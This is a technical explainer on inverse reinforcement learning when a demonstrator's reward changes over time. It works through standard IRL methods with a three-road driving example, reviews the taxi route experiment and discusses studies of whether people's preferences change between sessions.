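# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator's reward changes

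## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from a person's behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations a person met and the actions they took. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number representing how much the person values it. Engineers have used IRL to teach a model helicopter difficult manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights, and to predict taxi drivers' routes. The standard methods assume that all the demonstrations reflect one reward function. This assumption does not always hold, since the same driver may want to arrive early on Monday and enjoy the view on Sunday.

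### The Markov decision process

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes first. Someone writes down a reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of decisions that follow one another in time. It has five parts:

- the environment states, which are the situations in the world that the method observes, such as the junction where a car stands and the traffic there;
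- the actions open to the person in each of them;
- the transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in environment state s leads to environment state s′ (the motorway might lead to clear traffic with probability 0.9 and to a jam with probability 0.1);
- the reward function r(s, a);
- the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next environment state depends only on the current one and the action, and not on how the person got there.

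A policy gives the probability of each action in each environment state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 4 make a return of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. Because the transitions and the policy can both involve chance, Gleave and Toyer (2022) score a policy by its expected return, the average over all the paths it might produce, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal policy has the highest expected return possible.

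### Turning the problem round

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of inferring the reward from the behaviour. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, one of his reasons was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function. Another was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from a demonstrator and learning the demonstrator's reward is useful along the way.

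*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats Russell's reason for inferring a person's reward instead of copying their policy, which is that the reward transfers better. Even a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. When a road closes, for example, knowing what a driver wants helps more than a table of which way they turn at each junction.

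Writing the reward by hand, the obvious alternative, is hard for many tasks. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander gives the example of driving, where the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are difficult to spell out.

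Arora and Doshi formally define the problem as finding the reward function that "best explains" a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process whose reward function is missing. Classical methods assume the transition function is known. They differ in what they count as a good explanation, which depends on how they assume a person's reward leads to action.

### Rewards built from features

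A real environment has far too many environment states for a method to learn a separate number for each. Most of the classical work therefore describes every option by a few measured properties, called features, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

The φs are the features, which the designer chooses, and the ws are the weights, which the method has to find.

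A driver at a junction can take any of three roads to the same town. Each road has two features, speed and scenery. Their values are (1, 0) for the motorway, (0.75, 0.75) for the ordinary road and (0, 1) for the scenic road. The driver is in a hurry and has weights (4, 0), so each unit of speed is worth 4 and scenery is worth nothing. The rewards of the three roads are therefore 4, 3 and 0. The whole trip counts as one decision, so the discount has no effect and the return is the reward of the chosen road.

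In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model of route preferences on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded from over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip. Such a model can cover places where the driver has never been because it attaches value to properties such as the speed limit or the number of lanes, rather than to particular streets.

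A policy's feature expectations are the discounted sums of each feature along a path, averaged over the paths the policy produces. When the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its reward weight. Gleave and Toyer point out that a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator therefore earns the same expected return under the demonstrator's true reward, whatever the true weights are. This means a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding the right weights. In practice, the learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded demonstrations.

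### Choice with mistakes

If the driver in a hurry always chose the best road, they would take the motorway every time, but real behaviour is less consistent. A method that assumes perfect choice cannot explain the day the driver took the ordinary road, and some sets of demonstrations are not optimal under any non-trivial reward.

The usual repair is Boltzmann choice, a model in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). For the three roads this means

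P(road) = exp(β × r(road)) / [sum of exp(β × r) over all three roads]

In a problem with many steps, the expected return after an action replaces r. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0, the driver picks each road a third of the time regardless of reward, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best road approaches 1.

With β = 1, the exponentials of 4, 3 and 0 are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7. The driver in a hurry therefore takes the motorway with probability 0.721, the ordinary road with 0.265 and the scenic road with 0.013. The driver's feature expectations are 0.920 for speed and 0.212 for scenery.

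The exponential form follows from assuming that the driver maximises the expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Setting the derivative for each road to zero gives log P(road) = β × r(road) + a constant, which is Boltzmann choice. At β = 1 the probabilities above have an expected reward of 3.68 and an entropy of 0.64, or 4.33 in all, while always taking the motorway scores only 4 because its entropy is 0. Gleave and Toyer likewise describe the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising. They point out the benefit that poor actions can be explained as random mistakes, and no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) bases its method on the related principle of maximum entropy.

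But people's mistakes are not all random. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call Boltzmann choice the most commonly used model of human feedback and also "clearly wrong". One of their examples, taken from Smitha Milli, is an unskilled chess player who makes bad moves because they don't see better ones. A method that assumes all mistakes are random may infer that the player is trying to lose. Even when a person's wants never change, the inferred reward can be wrong if the model of how they choose is wrong.

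### Many rewards for one behaviour

A second difficulty would remain even if the model of choice were perfect. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Many different weights on speed and scenery can explain why a driver who never errs always takes the motorway. The weights (4, 0) explain it, and so do (4, 1), which give the roads rewards of 4, 3.75 and 1. The weights (0, −1) also explain it. They describe someone who is indifferent to speed and dislikes scenery, and they give rewards of 0, −0.75 and −1. In general, any weights will do as long as the weight on speed is at least as large as both the weight on scenery and three times that weight.

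The weights (0, 0) also satisfy that condition. If every road has reward zero, no road is better than another, so the driver's choice of the motorway is optimal. The same holds in every Markov decision process, because all policies are optimal under an all-zero reward. Since this reward fits any behaviour, it is useless for explaining a particular one.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to the reward of every road, or doubling all the rewards, doesn't change which road is best. But the difference between the weights (4, 0) and (0, −1) matters when the options change. If the motorway closes and a slow tunnel with features (0.5, 0) opens, the ordinary road beats the tunnel by 3 to 2 under the first weights, but the tunnel wins by 0 to −0.75 under the second. Gleave and Toyer note that such differences may appear only in environment states that never occurred in the demonstrations,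 which is where a learner has to rely on the reward.

Arora and Doshi therefore prefer to judge a learned reward by how much value the policy derived from it loses under the true reward. They advise against using the numerical distance between the two rewards. For the driver in a hurry, the loss is 1 if the policy takes the ordinary road and 4 if it takes the scenic road.

More varied evidence narrows the set of candidate rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved that watching a person in a single task can never identify the reward. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use their procedure, which amounts to a binary search. For example, the learner could add a penalty to the motorway, in units of reward, and see whether the driver still takes it. A driver who takes the motorway at a penalty of 0.5 but not at 2 values it over the ordinary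 road by an amount between the two. Each further penalty, set at the midpoint of the remaining range, halves that range, so ten halvings narrow it about a thousandfold. The procedure cannot detect a constant added to every reward, but such a constant affects no choice in any task. Amin and colleagues state that the person's own reward must be the same in every task.

Random mistakes also help identify the reward. Under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals β times the difference between their rewards. For the driver in a hurry, the ratio of motorway to ordinary road gives a difference of 1, and the ratio of motorway to scenic road gives a difference of 4. Given β = 1 and the two features, only the weights (4, 0) produce these differences. The all-zero reward is ruled out because it predicts that each road gets a third of the trips. The weights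 here are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them under the stated assumptions. If β is unknown, one ambiguity returns, because weights of (2, 0) with β = 2 give the same probabilities as (4, 0) with β = 1. It is then impossible to tell from the record whether the driver has strong preferences or rarely makes mistakes.

### The cognitive state

The driver described so far is always in a hurry. To describe a driver who is only sometimes in a hurry, Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process, alongside the environment state. The cognitive state is everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. (Many IRL papers use θ for the reward weights, which are w here.) Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, called the state-specific reward, so the same action in the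 same environment state can be worth different amounts in different cognitive states. The transition function now covers both kinds of state, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

A state-specific reward function assigns a number to every situation, including those the person meets only in another cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who has an automated personal trainer. When she is tired, she does not want it to nudge her to exercise. When she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and resent them. Her two reward functions therefore assign different numbers to the same nudge in the same situation.

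Carroll and colleagues deliberately define R_θ broadly, as what a state-of-the-art method would learn about how the person currently evaluates things. Current methods do not separate preference from belief, appetite or bias, so the inferred reward can include all of them. This is why they refer to cognitive states rather than preferences. Under this definition, a person's reward can change when they refuse a second breakfast because they are full, or avoid a road because they have heard about an accident. One can object that the person's preferences have not changed in either case, and Carroll and colleagues largely agree that shifts like these should generally not count as changes of reward.

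The line between the cognitive state and the environment state therefore depends partly on what the record contains. If the data included the driver's diary, "meeting at nine" could be one more fact about the environment, and a single reward function could give a high reward to speed on days with a meeting and to scenery on days without. Carroll and colleagues consider the general version of this approach, which includes θ itself in the environment state, and reply that it does not settle which of a person's reward functions a machine ought to serve. An observer who wants only to infer the rewards has a more practical problem, because the record shows the junction and the road taken but not whether the driver was in a hurry.

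Suppose the driver has two cognitive states. When the driver is in a hurry, the weights are (4, 0), as before. When the driver is relaxed, the weights are (0, 4), so the rewards of the three roads are 0, 3 and 4. The junction, the roads, their features and β = 1 stay the same.

| Road | Speed, scenery | Reward in a hurry | Probability in a hurry | Reward when relaxed | Probability when relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
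| Motorway | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.721 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Ordinary road | (0.75, 0.75) | 3 | 0.265 | 3 | 0.265 |
| Scenic road | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.013 | 4 | 0.721 |

The relaxed driver's feature expectations are 0.212 for speed and 0.920 for scenery, which are the hurried driver's two values swapped. In both cognitive states, the ordinary road is second best and the driver takes it on about a quarter of trips.

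## Where do the standard methods assume that the reward is fixed?

The standard IRL methods have no variable for whether the driver is in a hurry. They fit one reward function to the whole record, and each method assumes a fixed reward at a particular line of its mathematics. Most later work builds on three papers. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the exact condition that a reward must meet, Abbeel and Ng (2004) compared features instead of searching for the true reward, and Ziebart's maximum-entropy paper (2008) assigned a probability to every path.

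### One policy and one reward vector

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Ng and Russell begins with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's entire policy. The policy picks one action in each environment state. The names of the actions don't matter, so we can call the chosen action a₁ in every state. The reward is a list R with one number for each environment state. For each action a, row s of the table P_a gives the probability of moving from environment state s to each possible next state.

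Let V be the list of expected returns from each environment state when the person follows the policy. Each entry is the reward here plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

V = R + γP_a₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. Suppose the person takes another action a once and then returns to the policy. The reward R(s) of the current environment state is the same whichever action they take, so it drops out of the comparison. The proof that Oh gives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, therefore arrives at P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every action a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

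(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Read from right to left, the condition begins with R, the unknown reward. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so each entry is the expected number of visits to one environment state by a person who starts in another and follows the policy, with later visits counting for less. At γ = 0.9, someone who stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to it. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state under the policy. The first factor, P_a₁ − P_a, is the difference in transition probabilities between the policy's action and the alternative. The full product has one entry for each state, and a negative entry would mean that the person could do better there by departing from the policy.

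We can apply this to the three roads by treating each road as an environment state that the driver enters from the junction, and letting every road end in a town with reward 0. For a driver who always takes the motorway, the condition at the junction reduces to R(motorway) ≥ R(ordinary road) and R(motorway) ≥ R(scenic road). The hurried driver's rewards of 4, 3 and 0 satisfy these inequalities by margins of 1 and 4.

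The assumption of a fixed reward is in the symbols R and a₁. R does not vary with the day or the driver's cognitive state, and a₁ is a single choice at each junction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, applies the same requirement to whole policies, so the observed policy must be worth at least as much as every other policy under one shared reward vector. A driver who takes the motorway on Monday and the scenic road on Sunday has no single a₁ at the junction, so the observer must decide which of the two is the policy before writing down the condition.

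### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The all-zero reward meets the condition, along with infinitely many others. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule for choosing one. As Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) put it in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, the rule selects the reward that makes the demonstrated policy as good as possible relative to the next-best alternative. It is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

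maximise Σ_s min_{a≠a₁} [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The first sum is the margin, the total value that the person would lose by taking the second-best action once in each environment state. Without the bound R_max, scaling up R would increase the margin without limit. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The version taught at Brown University (2024) has the same bound and penalty, but adds up the loss over all the other actions instead of only the second-best.

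The program's choice of rewards can be far from the true ones even for a driver who never changes. Suppose R_max = 4 and λ = 0.75 for the driver who always takes the motorway. Raising the motorway's reward by 1 adds 1 to the margin and 0.75 to the penalty, so the program raises it to 4. Lowering the rewards of the other two roads by 1 each also adds 1 to the margin, but it adds 1.5 to the penalty, so they stay at 0. The program returns rewards of 4, 0 and 0, while the driver's own are 4, 3 and 0. The observed policy shows only that the ordinary road isn't the best, and the penalty keeps its estimated reward at 0.

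For large environments, Ng and Russell use a reward built from features and check the condition on a sample of states. Brown University's slides also replace the hard condition with a soft penalty, because there may be no weights that make the observed policy optimal. When no useful reward fits, a hard condition would allow only trivial rewards, such as zero, which would at least show the misfit. The soft penalty instead gives the least bad weights, and the result doesn't show whether the features were poorly chosen or the person's reward changed.

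In practice the observer rarely knows the whole policy, so Ng and Russell's last algorithm works from recorded trajectories. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes its steps. The algorithm starts with a random policy, finds reward weights under which the expert's estimated value is higher than the random policy's, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats with the new policy added to the comparison. It estimates the expert's value by averaging over the trajectories, and so treats them all as samples from one unknown policy, which replaces the known policy in the original condition.

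### Averaging before inference

Abbeel and Ng made this average the centre of their method. They assume a "true" reward with one vector of weights, w*. From m demonstrations they estimate the expert's feature expectations as

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The inner sum adds up the discounted features along demonstration i, and the outer sum averages the results over all m demonstrations. The rest of the algorithm uses only μ̂_E:

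1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

For the hurried driver, μ̂_E is (0.920, 0.212). Suppose the algorithm starts from "always take the scenic road", with features (0, 1). The weights that best separate the driver from this policy are about (0.76, −0.65), and the best policy for those weights is the motorway. The weights that best separate the driver from both policies are about (0.71, 0.71), and the best policy for those is the ordinary road. Once all three roads are on the list, a mixture of 72.1% motorway, 26.5% ordinary road and 1.3% scenic road reproduces the driver's features exactly, so the margin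 falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

The last weights it tried value scenery as highly as speed, although this driver doesn't care about scenery at all. Abbeel and Ng promise only performance close to the expert's, and their proof rests on one step:

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The step multiplies the average features of the learner, μ(π), and of the expert, μ_E, by a single w*. This is valid when the weights are constant, because multiplying before or after averaging gives the same answer, but it fails when they vary. If the driver takes the motorway in a hurry and the scenic road when relaxed, each trip earns 4, so the average reward is 4. But the average weights are (2, 2) and the average features are (0.5, 0.5), which gives a dot product of 2.

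The mixing in the example is also part of the published method. Abbeel and Ng have the learner choose a policy by weighted random selection at the start of each trajectory and follow it to the end. A driver whose cognitive state for the whole trip is set before departure would produce a record in the same way. Abbeel and Ng use mixtures only to imitate the expert and do not consider that the expert's own behavior might be a mixture.

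The driving experiment in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" included a demonstrator with several rewards. One author drove a simulated car on a highway in five styles, for two minutes each. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style, and it gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. It ran separately on each style, however, so the experimenters had sorted the demonstrations by reward before inference began.

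### One set of weights in every term

Matching averages leaves a choice open, because in a city with thousands of routes many different distributions over routes have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that expresses no preference beyond what the averages require. Let ζ be a path, f_ζ the sum of the features along it, and f̃ the average of those sums over the demonstrations. The problem is to

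maximise −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1

The usual technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, with w for the features and c for the total probability, and then set the derivative for each path to zero. This gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f_ζ + c = 0, and therefore

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. There is one multiplier per feature because there is one constraint per feature, and each constraint concerns the average of the whole dataset. For the three roads, where a path is a single decision, the formula is Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

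To find w, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations:

L(w) = Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | w) = m [w·f̃ − log Z(w)]

The fixed reward is visible in the middle expression. The path ζᵢ has an index i for the demonstration and w has none, so the same weights must account for every trip. On the right the individual trips have disappeared, leaving only their number and average features. Divided by m, the gradient is

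f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | w) f_ζ

or observed features minus expected features. If a model starts from weights of (0, 0), it expects each road a third of the time and so expects 0.583 for both speed and scenery. For the hurried driver the gradient is then 0.920 − 0.583 = 0.337 for speed and 0.212 − 0.583 = −0.371 for scenery. The first step raises the weight on speed and lowers the weight on scenery. In environments without randomness the likelihood has a single peak, so small steps uphill cannot get stuck at a lower one. For this driver the peak lies at (4, 0), where the expected features equal the observed ones.

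Because a road network has too many paths to list, the algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute the total exponentiated reward of all the paths onward from each environment state. These totals give the probability of each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to compute how often the driver is expected to pass through each environment state, and uses these expected visits to compute the expected features.

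### The taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded at all times of day over 12 weeks. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each treated as a state, and 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments.

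Each destination makes a slightly different Markov decision process. The authors assume that the weights do not depend on the destination, so that "a single reward weight can be learned from many MDPs". They also call the result the drivers' "collective utility function". One vector w therefore covers every segment within a trip, every trip in the 12 weeks and all 25 drivers. For instance, the fitted model adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment, regardless of the driver or the time of day.

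Each model had to predict the route between a known start and destination. The simplest predicted the route with the shortest expected travel time. Maximum-margin planning chose weights under which the demonstrated route scored better than the alternatives by a margin. The action-based model applied Boltzmann choice at every junction.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted | Average log probability of the route |
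|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The two probabilistic models differ in how they treat branching. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits the driver's choice evenly at the first junction, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The gap of 1.06 in log probability means the maximum-entropy model gave the observed routes almost three times the probability, on a geometric average.

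The lead in predicted distance is much smaller, at about one percentage point over the best action-based result, though Ziebart and colleagues report it as statistically significant. All the models compared used one set of costs for every driver, so the experiment shows which way of fitting a shared reward predicts best, but doesn't test whether drivers shared one. The maximum-entropy model missed more than a tenth of the route on 47% of the trips. Those misses could come from random choice, features the model left out, differences between drivers or changes in a single driver over time.

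The model does allow for one hidden fact about the driver, the destination. For each candidate destination, the method computes how probable the route so far would be and combines this with how often drivers go there. The destination can vary from trip to trip in this calculation because every candidate uses the same w.

### When the environment is random

The derivation above assumes that the driver's actions determine the path. If the motorway might be jammed, the path also depends on chance. The 2008 paper handles this with an approximation that multiplies exp(w·f_ζ) by the probability of the random events along the path. The approximation is good when randomness has little effect on behaviour, but otherwise it makes risky actions look too attractive.

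Suppose that the hurried driver's motorway is clear with probability 0.9, for a reward of 4, and jammed with probability 0.1, for a reward of 0. The motorway's expected reward is 3.6. The approximation instead averages the exponentials of the rewards, 0.9 × 54.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 49.2, which corresponds to a guaranteed reward of 3.90. It predicts that the driver takes the motorway on 70% of trips, whereas Boltzmann choice with the expected reward predicts 63%.

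Ziebart and his co-workers removed this error in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. As Vroman explains, the new objective makes each action depend only on what the environment has revealed by then, so that the driver cannot choose the motorway in the knowledge that it will be clear. The solution works backwards in time. In the notation of Shehab and colleagues, it is

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V_{t+1}(s′)

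V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

P_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q is the value of an action, now averaged over what may happen next, and V is the value of an environment state for a person who chooses with some randomness. Shehab and colleagues give r a subscript t because they study rewards that change with time. The standard method uses the same equations without the subscript.

Later methods based on neural networks also assume a fixed reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) adopts the causal-entropy objective with one cost function c, a reward with its sign reversed, and one expert policy π_E. It assumes that the trajectories are samples from π_E and uses them to estimate the expert's expected cost. The cost is no longer a weighted sum of features and can be far more flexible, but the same c must still explain every trajectory.

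### Why hold the reward fixed?

The early work was mostly about teaching machines to do tasks. Vroman calls the demonstrator "the expert" because the methods assume that this person succeeds in maximising reward, and she says a central assumption is that the expert's behaviour shows what it means to do the task well. Abbeel and Ng likewise treat the reward function as the best definition of "the task". On this view, w* describes the task more than the person. A pilot who demonstrates the same helicopter manoeuvre ten times has the same goal each time, and any differences between the flights are imperfections. The assumption that the reward is fixed is much less secure for the other use that Ng and Russell had in mind, finding out what a natural system is optimising, because nobody has set an animal or a commuter a task that stays the same from day to day.

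There is also a practical reason, which is that pooling supplies data. Abbeel and Ng prove that, to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. For a single decision with two features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,750 trips. The bound is cautious, since two minutes of driving were enough for each style in the simulator. But the number of trips rises with the square of the precision, and an observer who splits the record between two cognitive states has to meet the requirement twice.

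In the extreme case where each demonstration has its own weights, the data constrain them very little. Suppose the only evidence is one trip on the motorway. The weights (4, 0) give that trip a probability of 0.72, (10, 0) give it 0.92, and (0, −10) give it more than 0.99. Maximum likelihood then has no best estimate, because making the weights larger can always improve the fit. The estimate stays at (4, 0) only because of the other trips, including those on which the driver took a worse road.

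Shehab and colleagues show that when the reward may change at every time step, any choice of values V_t, one for each environment state and step, yields a reward sequence that reproduces the observed policy exactly. With 100 environment states and ten steps, the observer can choose 1,000 numbers freely, compared with 100 when the reward never changes and the task has no end. More data can reduce this ambiguity only if the reward stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can identify the reward of a maximum-entropy agent from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided that the reward is the same in both.

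A fixed reward is still an assumption about the demonstrator, and people don't seem to make it about each other. Vroman's survey describes experiments by Baker and colleagues on how people infer someone's goal from their movements. The researchers compared three models of what observers assume about goals, and the model in which goals can change over time best matched the observers' judgments.

### Random mistakes and changing rewards

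Maximum-entropy methods allow a driver to take different roads on different days, but they treat this variation as noise. Under fixed weights, every trip is an independent draw from the same probabilities. For the hurried driver, a lower β makes both alternatives to the motorway more common, but the scenic road remains the rarest choice. When the driver relaxes, the scenic road becomes the most common choice, which no value of β can produce with the hurried driver's weights.

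The likelihood also doesn't depend on when the departures occur. If a driver takes the motorway on 15 trips and the scenic road on 5, the probability of this record is P(motorway)¹⁵ × P(scenic road)⁵ for any weights, whether the scenic trips fall on five consecutive Sundays or are scattered at random. The fitted weights are therefore the same in both cases. Order within a trip doesn't matter either, because a path enters the formula only through its summed features. A driver who hurries at first and then slows down to enjoy the view can produce the same sums as one who does the reverse.

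Ziebart and colleagues note that maximum-margin planning has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they say happens quite often. They give two typical causes, imperfect behaviour and a model that leaves out part of the relevant situation. Their own method treats imperfect behaviour as randomness. For incomplete models, they propose adding features such as time of day and weather, which could explain why drivers avoid a certain road only at rush hour.

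A single w can represent some changes in the driver if the designer adds the right features. A "weekday" feature has the same value on all three roads, so it adds the same amount to each road's reward and doesn't affect the choice between them. The designer has to include separate features for weekday speed and weekend speed, and likewise for scenery, which doubles the number of weights. Giving each of the 22 taxi features its own weight for every hour of the day would take 528 weights. The model would still treat a Monday when the driver has the day off as a commuting day.

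## Do people's rewards change while they are being observed?

Using one set of weights per driver is a harmless simplification if the driver's evaluations stay the same throughout the recording. The Pittsburgh taxi recordings covered 12 weeks, long enough for a driver to get tired, hear about roadworks or move house. Researchers have looked for such changes by repeating survey questions, analysing economic games and following taxis from month to month. Their main difficulty is that a person whose reward is fixed but whose choices are partly random also gives different answers on different days.

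### Kinds of change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research from several fields on how preferences change. Some changes last minutes or hours. Hunger and arousal, for example, alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Other changes take decades, as when older people come to care more about emotionally valuable relationships. Time alone can also reverse a choice. When two rewards are both far off, people often plan to wait for the better, later one, but then prefer the earlier one once it is immediately available.

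Sorting reward changes by cause helps when inferring rewards from behaviour, because different causes tend to produce different patterns of behaviour.

| Cause | Usual time scale | Example | Pattern in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing cognitive state, such as hunger, fatigue or hurry | Minutes to days | The driver is late for a meeting | The driver goes back and forth between roads |
| Lasting change of preference | Months to years | The driver comes to care about scenery | Later trips differ from earlier ones |
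| Changed belief | Sudden, until new information arrives | The driver hears that the motorway is jammed | The driver switches roads abruptly |
| Giving the demonstrations | Builds up during the recording | The driver grows fond of a road by choosing it | Later choices depend on earlier ones |

The table includes changed beliefs because standard methods don't separate them from preferences. Whether a change counts as passing or lasting depends on the length of the recording. A tiring month at work is a passing condition in a ten-year recording, but it affects every trip in a one-week recording made during that month.

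### The same question on different days

The most direct way to look for change is to give people the same choice again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption before diagnosis. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so a participant who finished the study judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeats hard to recognise. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

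On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. A person who answered the same comparison ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their own majority answer about 38% of the time.

A fixed reward can produce the observed range. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, a person picks the patient they value less in about 6% of choices if the two values differ by 2.75, and in 20% if they differ by 1.39. The hurried driver in the road example takes a road other than the motorway on 28% of trips, though their weights never change.

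Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise. Participants changed their answers more often when the comparison was difficult for them, meaning that a model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. They also did so more often when they took longer to answer or relied on more features. But under Boltzmann choice, a fixed reward would also produce the link with difficulty, because people make more random mistakes between options of similar value.

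The time between sessions gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random mistakes alone would cause the same amount of disagreement whether the sessions were one day or ten days apart. But the trend is weak. The rank correlation between agreement and the time gap was −0.12, so the gap accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ranks.

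To see who was changing, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median twice, once by how steady their repeated answers were and once by how closely their session models agreed. This put 147 people in the steadier half both times, 153 in the less steady half both times, and 104 in the steadier half only once. These counts don't show how many people's preferences changed, because a median split puts about half the participants on each side however steady they are.

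Participants with steady answers relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired and looking for a shortcut. The 153 least steady participants kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. The study measures this shift by adding up the changes from session to session, so the total can only grow, and errors in estimating the weights also add to it.

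The instability also made answers harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on held-out answers from the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady participants than for the 147 steadiest. The researchers also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on all participants' pooled answers. The gap narrowed to 5 points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

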